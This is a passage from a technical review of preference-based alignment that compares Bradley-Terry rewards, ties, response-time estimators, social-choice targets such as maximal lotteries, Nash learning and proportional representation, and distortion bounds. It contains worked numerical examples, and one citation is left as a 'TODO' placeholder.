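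The paper's two demonstrations don't depend on the labels being anonymous. Both fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. When the conflict was strong, the fitted weights were close to zero. The mean squared error was 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. If these are errors in predicted win rates, they correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points. In the second demonstration, the ratio of within-group to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups became more diverse. A single reward would make the same errors if every label came with a name and a group, because it can't use that information. The demonstrations therefore show that good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy within groups, but they don't rule out a better model that could separate the groups.

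The paper proposes that developers disclose subgroup composition, the estimates within each subgroup, the size of the identification gap and how much the results depend on the assumed mixture. Checking the subgroup estimates requires data that identify group members or link their answers, but developers could test sensitivity to the assumed mixture with anonymous data.

### Ties as a third response

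Letting annotators declare a tie can work much like adding a third response. In the Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportion

e^(g/2) : e^(−g/2) : 2ν,

where g is the reward gap divided by τ and ν sets how common ties are. When ν = 1/2, people declare a tie exactly as often as they would choose a third response whose reward was halfway between the other two. In the length example, 12 percent of long-short comparisons would be ties in the opposed population and 25 percent in the partly indifferent one, the same as the figures for the medium response.

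Ties help because their probability depends on the size of the reward gap between two responses and not its direction, so opposite preferences don't cancel. But as with ordinary choices, a developer can't infer the temperature from them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the Davidson model to train on ties, and *TODO* uses another extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Either method lets a developer keep tied pairs, but to learn about different types of user from them, the developer would also have to model more than one reward.

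### Noise, lasting disagreement and indifference

A 50 percent win rate can mean that everyone's choices are noisy, that users are permanently split, or that nobody has a preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of answer separate these cases without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. In the three extreme cases, people would answer as follows:

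| | Forced choices for A | Same person changes their answer | Declines to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy agreement | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Widespread indifference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

For a given pair, let m be the probability that a person prefers A minus the probability that they prefer B. Write μ for the average of m across people, L for its variance and α for the average probability of having no strict preference. L measures lasting disagreement, because it depends on differences between people that persist when they answer again. (Saravanan and colleagues call it τ.)

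If people without a preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose, A's win rate is (1 + μ)/2, so forced choices determine μ. Everything else can vary within the limits

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and L ≤ 1 − α − μ².

With a 70 percent win rate, μ is 0.4, so up to 60 percent of answers could come from people with no preference. If none do, L could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

Asking the same person twice determines L, because two answers per person reveal how much the probability of choosing A varies between people. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and a person's answers are independent given their preferences, L is the covariance of the two answers, Y₁ and Y₂:

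Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m²] − μ² = L.

The same quantity has a simple interpretation in terms of disagreement. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person asked twice gives different answers with probability (1 − μ² − L)/2. Hence

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = L/2.

In both the united and divided populations, A wins 45 percent of the time and two different people disagree 49.5 percent of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers at the same rate in the united population, but only 34.9 percent of the time in the divided one. L is therefore zero in the united population and about 0.29 in the divided one.

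Repeated forced choices can't separate noise from indifference, because both look like coin tosses. Letting people decline to choose determines α and μ but not L. A developer needs both kinds of data to determine all three.

Even then, the three numbers don't determine the average reward. If nobody declines to choose, the divided population and the two equal camps from the previous section have the same three numbers but different best responses. Whether a person who chooses at random is noisy or indifferent also makes little difference to a developer who maximises average reward, since the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of zero in both cases. The distinction is more useful for deciding what to do next. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking for more information when α is high, personalising when only L is high, and treating disagreement as noise when both are low.

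The fair coin assumption is optimistic, because people with no preference may not choose at random. Suppose 40 percent of people have no preference but pick the longer response when forced to choose, while the rest are evenly split. The longer response wins 70 percent of the time, and asking the same people again only makes the habit look like a lasting preference. Letting people decline to choose would expose the habit. But people may also decline because the task is tiring or the prompt is offensive, and α combines these refusals with true ties and with responses that people find impossible to compare.

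The evidence so far comes entirely from simulations. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that called for each of their three actions, with 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to decline. Forced choices alone identified the right action about as often as guessing, and only all the data combined did so reliably. The simulations used the constructions from the proofs, so they check the mathematics but can't show whether people behave this way.

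To guarantee the right action for one question in this simulation with 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with an option to decline. The simulation suggests that far fewer are enough, but most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, so a developer would have to combine information from similar questions.

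### Response times

Rankings and abstentions take some effort to collect. Response times require no additional question, and they can reveal how strong a preference is even when the choice is nearly certain. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use them to estimate average reward from anonymous annotators who answer only once.

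They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision-making in psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about A and B until it reaches a threshold. The evidence starts at zero and changes at an average rate of v, the person's reward gap, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing A is

σ(2bv),

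which is the Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1/(2b). A higher threshold makes people slower but more consistent.

The average time to decide is (b/v) tanh(bv), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The time is longest for someone who is indifferent and falls as the preference gets stronger. Response times can therefore distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50, even though the win rates for the two are nearly the same.

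Take the united and divided populations again, with τ = 1, and suppose an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average:

| Population | Share choosing A | Average time for A | Average time for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 45% | 10.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Divided | 45% | 7.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

In the divided population, many people who choose A strongly prefer it, so they decide faster. This difference appears in the response times even when respondents are anonymous.

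### From times to average reward

To estimate the average gap, Echenique and colleagues give every answer a score w(t) that depends on the response time t. They count the score as positive for A and negative for B, then average over people. For a person with gap v, the choice and the response time are independent, and the choice (again +1 or −1) averages tanh(bv). So the signed score averages v if w(t) averages v/tanh(bv). They prove that only one smooth function does this for every v:

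w(t) = Σ_k (c_k²/t − 1) e^(−c_k²/(2t)) / Σ_k (−1)^k c_k e^(−c_k²/(2t)),

where c_k = (2k + 1)b and k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. For quick answers, this is close to b/t − 1/b. On the time scale of the example, choosing A after 2, 4, 10 or 20 seconds scores about 8, 3, 0.3 or 0.01. The average score has the right expected value for any distribution of preferences.

The threshold b is usually unknown, but the fastest answers reveal it. When someone answers extremely quickly, random fluctuations must have carried the evidence to the threshold almost at once, and how rarely this happens depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. To measure this, Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over all answers. As λ grows, the fastest answers dominate the average, and

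−log(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ)

approaches b. This converges slowly, so they combine the values at λ and 4λ in a way that cancels the largest error. Substituting the estimated threshold into the score still gives the true average gap in the limit of unlimited data, provided that everyone has the same threshold and the gaps are bounded. If rewards are weighted sums of features, regressing the scores on the feature differences gives the average weights.

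This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues, because response times give extra information about annotators. In tests on synthetic data and on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the method performed as well as a version given the threshold. The baseline that used only choices stopped improving at a fixed level of error.

Choosing between two payments is much simpler than reading two long answers from a language model. The method needs the time a person spends deciding, but a website would normally record the time since the responses appeared. An uncorrected delay of 2 seconds would turn a 2-second decision into a 4-second one and lower its score from 8 to 3. Very fast answers have such high scores that a few accidental clicks could distort the average. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for reading time, but standard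 alignment datasets don't record response times, so nobody has tested the method on them.

### When decision thresholds differ

Echenique and colleagues point out that a common threshold means a common temperature, and they discuss adjustments for cases where thresholds differ. Without an adjustment, the method can badly underestimate how strong careful people's preferences are, because it treats slow responses as evidence of weak preferences.

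Suppose some people are hasty, with a threshold of 0.5, and others are careful, with a threshold of 1. The estimated threshold would approach 0.5, because the hasty group gives nearly all the fastest answers. A careful person with a reward gap of 1 would then have an average score of only about 0.12. If 60 percent of users are hasty and prefer B by 0.5, while 40 percent are careful and prefer A by 1, the true average favours A by 0.10, but the method would estimate the average at about −0.25 and choose B.

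Knowing each person's threshold would correct this error, but estimating it would require several answers from the same person, and the method would lose its main advantage. A deeper problem would also remain, because the model assumes that one unit of reward makes evidence accumulate equally fast, relative to the noise, in everyone. Fluent readers notice differences between responses sooner, so they would still appear to care more. Using response times replaces one assumption about how to compare people with another, though the new one may be easier to test.

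### Using only the order of response times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about response times. It assumes only that faster answers tend to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those one annotator made in one session.

The method sorts the comparisons in each group from the fastest answer to the slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the end. It then fits a reward whose gaps between chosen and rejected responses follow this order as closely as possible. The imaginary comparison encourages positive gaps, so the fitted reward also tends to agree with the choices. If a group contains only one comparison, the training loss is the same as under the Bradley-Terry model.

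An annotator who is twice as slow on every question produces the same ranking of questions by response time, so differences in reading speed or caution matter much less. Under suitable assumptions, the order of all reward gaps determines a shared reward up to scale and an additive constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy under a KL budget.

In simulations where Kaufmann and colleagues gave each group its own speed, the method needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the improvement came from the information in the times. The simulations included choices from a drift-diffusion model and from another response-time model. For language models, however, Kaufmann and colleagues measured preference strength by how many annotators agreed, so the experiments don't show that response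 times would help there.

The method fits one reward to everyone, and its weaker assumptions are a drawback when users disagree. It compares each annotator's answers only with one another, so it can learn that one person cares more about accuracy than brevity and another the reverse, but not which of them has more at stake. The average reward depends on how much each person has at stake.

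## Alignment targets that win rates determine

A developer with only anonymous comparisons can't in general find the policy that maximises average reward, but can choose a different target. Anonymous comparisons identify a target exactly when it takes the same value in every population with the same win rates. Average reward fails this test because the united and divided populations have the same win rate but different best responses. Any target calculated from win rates alone passes, provided annotators have compared every pair used in the calculation. Halpern and colleagues note that social choice theorists call voting rules that depend only on win rates C2 rules.

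Passing the test doesn't make a target a good one. A developer who always returns the reference policy also has an identified target.

### A population with a majority cycle

Suppose three groups of users rank the responses A, B and C as follows, and their choices are almost free of noise:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
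| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B 65 percent of the time, B beats C 75 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. If users give their first, second and third choices rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the average rewards are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C.

Coverage matters more when users have different rankings than when they share a reward. If nobody compared A with C, the other two win rates would imply, under a shared Bradley-Terry reward, that A beats C 85 percent of the time. With different rankings, they would imply only that at least 40 percent of users prefer A to C, so A might beat both rivals or, as here, lose to C.

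### Borda and Condorcet winners

The Borda winner is the response with the highest average win rate against sampled opponents. Under independent sampling, a fitted reward also ranks this response first. With uniform sampling, the Borda scores are 0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.450 for C, so B wins. The Borda winner is unique unless responses tie for the highest score, but it depends on how often each opponent is sampled. If 80 percent of the sampled opponents are A and the rest are split equally between B and C, the scores become 0.505, 0.405 and 0.555, and C wins.

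A Condorcet winner beats every other response in a majority vote. There can't be two, since each would have to beat the other, but there may be none. The win rates are enough to show that this population has none.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One can avoid breaking the cycle arbitrarily by choosing probabilities instead of a single response. A maximal lottery is a policy that no other policy beats on average, when one draws a response from each and asks the population which it prefers. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 50 points for B over C, 20 for C over A and 30 for A over B, so the lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Against this lottery, A wins

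0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.50

of the time, and so do B and C.

The maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, the lottery is unique except in special cases with ties, as Halpern and colleagues note. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' probabilities, but adding a near-duplicate can.

Doing better against C also makes B less likely under the lottery. If B beat C only 70 percent of the time, B's probability would be 0.22 instead of 0.20. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure, called non-monotonicity, among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

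Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a network that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer, then looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred response. In practice each player also pays a KL penalty. The best reply to an opponent then has the usual closed form, with the win rate against that opponent as the reward. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

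π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(p(y, π)/β),

where p(y, π) is the win rate of y against a response drawn from π. For any β above zero there is exactly one such policy. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it is about (0.44, 0.32, 0.24).

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that guarding against the worst possible opponent is needlessly pessimistic. They propose moving repeatedly from one response to another, choosing each new response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^U, where U measures how strongly people prefer y to the current response. The long-run frequencies of the responses give a unique policy. If U is the log-odds of a win, that policy is about (0.37, 0.35, 0.28) in this population. Koriyama and Liang prove that their method and Nash learning nearly agree when a single reward almost explains U, so the choice between them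 matters most when preferences are strongly cyclical.

### Win rate against a fixed policy

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the method that Azar and colleagues propose, maximises the win rate against a fixed policy μ minus a KL penalty. Its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(p(y, μ)/β).

This is the same formula as for Nash learning, except that the opponent doesn't change as the policy improves. With a uniform μ and β = 0.1, the result is (0.37, 0.44, 0.19). IPO therefore favours B, while Nash learning favours A.

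The solution is unique once μ, π_ref and β are fixed. IPO's usual training loss sets μ to the distribution that generated the responses, so a different sampling method gives a different target. A developer who knows the win rates could instead choose μ in advance and calculate the target whatever the sampling method, as long as it covers the pairs. If μ were the maximal lottery, every response would win half the time and IPO would return the reference policy.

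### Matching preferences

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want the model to produce responses in the proportions in which people prefer them. A KL penalty works against this because it passes on the reference policy's bias. If A beats B 60 percent of the time but the reference policy chooses A only 10 percent of the time, RLHF with β = τ raises the 10 percent to just 14 percent.

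One such target replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), whose average is the policy's entropy. When the temperature τ is 1, this is equivalent to using the KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, so the policy's odds of producing A rather than B equal the odds that people prefer A to B. For other temperatures, r/τ replaces r, so when users share a reward, the developer can find this policy without knowing the temperature.

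In the population with a cycle, no reward reproduces the win rates, so the policy can only match a fitted reward. Under uniform sampling, the resulting policy is (0.35, 0.38, 0.27). This policy is unique if the comparisons determine a finite fitted reward up to a constant, but it depends on how often annotators saw each pair.

Matching makes the most sense when a 60:40 split reflects two lasting opinions. If the 40 percent are mistakes, the model learns to make them 40 percent of the time. The method is also sensitive to paraphrases. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and someone adds an equally good paraphrase of A, the probability that the model chooses B falls from 40 to 25 percent.

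The entropy bonus also rewards gibberish, since most strings of tokens are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a version restricted to responses that resemble natural language. This version reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These results show that the trained model moved closer to the fitted reward, but not that it matches the preferences of a divided population.

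### Proportional representation without group labels

A policy represents groups proportionally if the probability of each response equals the share of users who rank it first. Win rates don't generally determine these shares. If half of the users rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, users split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly on every pair if all six rankings are equally common. But nobody ranks B first in the first population, while a third of users do in the second.

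Kim and colleagues show that the win rates still limit each share. Everyone whose first choice is A prefers it to B and to C, so the share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. Write u(y) for the lowest win rate of response y. Their policy makes each response's probability proportional to this limit:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

Each response then gets at least 1/Σ_z u(z) of its proportional probability. In the population with a cycle, the limits are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These add up to 1, so the win rates determine the shares, and the policy matches them exactly. When all pairs split evenly, each limit is 0.50 and the policy is uniform. If half of the users rank A first in that case, A gets two thirds of its proportional probability.

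No method that uses only win rates can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional probability for every population, where M is the number of responses. Any policy gives some response a probability of at most 1/M. If every pair splits evenly, that response could be the first choice of half the users, with the other half holding the reverse ranking. The general guarantee is very weak for a language model with many possible responses, but the developer can use the limits to calculate a better guarantee for a particular dataset.

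These limits assume that people always answer according to a fixed ranking. If everyone prefers A to B but noise makes them choose B 27 percent of the time, the calculation wrongly implies that at most 73 percent rank A first. When answers are noisy, the limits apply to what people would call their favourite at the moment they are asked.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. A method that always picks the Condorcet winner gives zero probability to every other response, including those that some people rank first. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that gradually shifts the policy towards the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

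In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, policies from RLHF and Nash learning won 78 and 77 percent of comparisons with a random film, but both gave some group's favourite zero probability. The proportional policy won only 60 percent, but the worst-represented group's favourite had 49 percent of its proportional probability. The gains were less consistent in a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter language model. When groups differed in preferred style, the worst-represented group got 50 percent of its proportional probability, compared with 38 percent under DPO, but when they differed in expertise, it got only 14 percent, compared with 13 percent under DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the model's responses into groups, so the language-model experiment didn't involve real users.

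### What each target depends on

In this table, "identified" means that unlimited anonymous comparisons of all pairs determine the target for every population. The last column shows whether the target can change when everyone's rewards stay the same but choices become more or less noisy.

| Target | Identified? | Depends on how pairs are sampled? | Changes with τ when users differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
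| Average reward | No | No | No |
| Max-min reward, relative to a baseline | No | No | No |
| Proportional representation of lasting first choices | No, though noiseless win rates limit the shares | No | No |
| Borda winner | Yes | Yes, unless the developer fixes the opponents | Yes |
| Condorcet winner | Yes, including whether one exists | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Yes, up to ties | No | Yes |
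| Win rate against μ | Yes | Yes, if μ is the sampling distribution | Yes |
| Preference matching with a fitted reward | Yes | Yes, if no reward fits exactly | Yes |

Comparisons identify only the targets that change with τ, which depend on how users choose. They fail to identify the rest, which depend on what users want. The population with a cycle and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 has no Condorcet winner when τ is near zero. At τ = 1, A beats B 51.7 percent of the time and C 51.4 percent of the time, so A is the Condorcet winner. At τ = 2, B narrowly beats A and also beats C, so B is the Condorcet winner. Although users' preferences stay the same, the maximal lottery changes from a mixture to always choosing A and then to always choosing B.

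### Measuring the loss in average reward

A developer who adopts an identified target may still want to know how much average reward this could lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst case over all populations of the highest average reward any allowed policy can achieve divided by the average reward of the policy the method returns. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the highest possible average reward. The paper assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same temperature.

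With unlimited data and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(τ) = 1 / ( 2τ tanh(1/(2τ)) )

when there are many responses. The proof uses the kind of ambiguity that the test for identification detects. Suppose τ = 0.1, and 4.8 percent of users give one special response a reward of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all others 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair splits evenly and no method can tell which response is special. The special response has an average reward of about 0.048 and the others about 0.0095, so a method that has to guess among many responses gets about a fifth of the possible reward.

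Nash learning achieves this limit. The proof starts from a bound on a single user's choices. If the user gives two responses rewards of v and v', then

σ((v − v')/τ) − 1/2 ≤ (L v − ℓ v')/τ,

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero and ℓ = τ(σ(1/τ) − 1/2) is its average slope between 0 and 1/τ. Averaging over users gives the same bound for win rates and average rewards. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average reward. So L times the Nash policy's average reward is at least ℓ times the highest possible average reward, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ = D(τ).

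The same argument works with a KL budget, for any reference policy and any sampling method that covers all pairs. With a KL penalty, the guarantee compares the Nash policy with policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than the Nash policy's.

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees than Nash learning. Their guarantees are the same because Gölz and colleagues allow every possible policy, which makes the two methods equivalent. Without a KL constraint and with independently drawn responses, their distortion is at most D(τ)². Under the same conditions, their worst-case distortion is at least about 1/τ when τ is small, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

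| τ | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning, with or without a KL budget | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 0.22 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees weaken as choices become less noisy, because nearly noiseless choices reveal which response a person prefers but almost nothing about how strongly.

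### How a KL budget can make RLHF much worse

With a KL budget, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO grows at least exponentially in 1/τ. Suppose τ = 0.1, and one user in 5,000 gives B a reward of 1 and gives A and C 0. Everyone else gives C a reward of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does (in 0.025 percent of comparisons, compared with 0.022 percent). If almost every comparison involves C, the fitted reward ranks B above A.

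Now suppose the reference policy splits its probability between A and B and almost never produces C. With a divergence budget of log 2, the new policy can choose A or B every time but cannot make C common. RLHF then chooses B nearly every time, for an average reward of 0.0002. Choosing A would give 0.1, so the distortion is about 500. Nash learning avoids this because its opponents have the same budget, so its policy has to do well against A instead of against C.

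This example requires the comparisons to come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Developers often sample responses from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. They also show that, for any given temperature, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. A developer who chooses which responses to pair, for instance to get more informative labels, therefore loses the guarantee that holds for independent sampling without a KL constraint.

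A large distortion can also correspond to a small loss. In the example with the special response, a distortion of 5 means losing about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio depends on the zero point of each user's utility scale, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. Distortion is useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions, but a distortion of 2.34 doesn't mean that an actual model's users get less than half of the possible benefit.

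### Guarantees for every group

A policy can do well on average across the whole population and still do poorly for some group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the result to groups that the developer lists in advance, such as beginners and people who write in Spanish. Its method, GLHF, gives users in different groups different policies. With enough data, it comes within a factor D(τ) of the best single policy for each group, for all groups at once.

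A separate Nash policy for each group would be enough if no groups overlapped, but a beginner who writes in Spanish belongs to two groups and can get only one policy. Training a policy for each combination of groups could require 2^K policies for K groups, each trained on little data. GLHF keeps one policy per group, combines those that apply to a user, and updates them after that user's single comparison. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

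The developer must know each user's groups during both training and use, so the comparisons are no longer fully anonymous. Knowing the groups isn't enough to identify the average reward within them, and if membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on D(τ). If the members of a group largely agree, the guarantee is much better. Let R be the average reward that members would get from their individual favourites minus the average they get from the best single policy. With unlimited data, GLHF loses at most (D(τ) − 1)R compared with that policy. At τ = 0.22 and R = 0.05, this bound is about 0.07.

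Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The ratings let them measure average reward directly, assuming that different people use the rating scale in the same way.

### Richer data or a voting rule

Some researchers keep average reward as the aim and conclude that developers should collect better data. Aiyer and Shao, for example, ask how many repeated answers would recover the average, and Halpern and colleagues point out that slightly richer data can make many more welfare goals achievable. The strongest reason to keep this aim is that a majority's mild preference shouldn't automatically outweigh serious harm to a few people, and win rates can hide that harm.

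Better data help only if the developer is willing to overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds when each user gives several linked answers. The bound applies to any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of probability if that response loses every majority vote. In their example, the response with the highest average reward narrowly loses every vote, so such a method can't choose it often, however much data it has about the minority.

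Others can reply that a voting criterion is legitimate in itself. People accept elections that don't measure how much each voter cares, partly because there is no agreed way to compare how strongly different people feel. A voting rule avoids that comparison, and can also reduce what people gain by exaggerating. In Kim and colleagues' film experiment, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF and about 1 point under Nash learning. Under a version of their proportional method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

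This defence is strongest when people disagree about values and no response seriously harms anyone. It also works better for votes than for noisy comparisons, because a person who chooses inconsistently in pooled comparisons partly cancels their own vote. That is why the Condorcet winner could change from A to B when only the noise changed. Someone who defends majority rule on the grounds of equal say should therefore want to know which response each person would choose on reflection. Finding that out may require asking the same person more than once.
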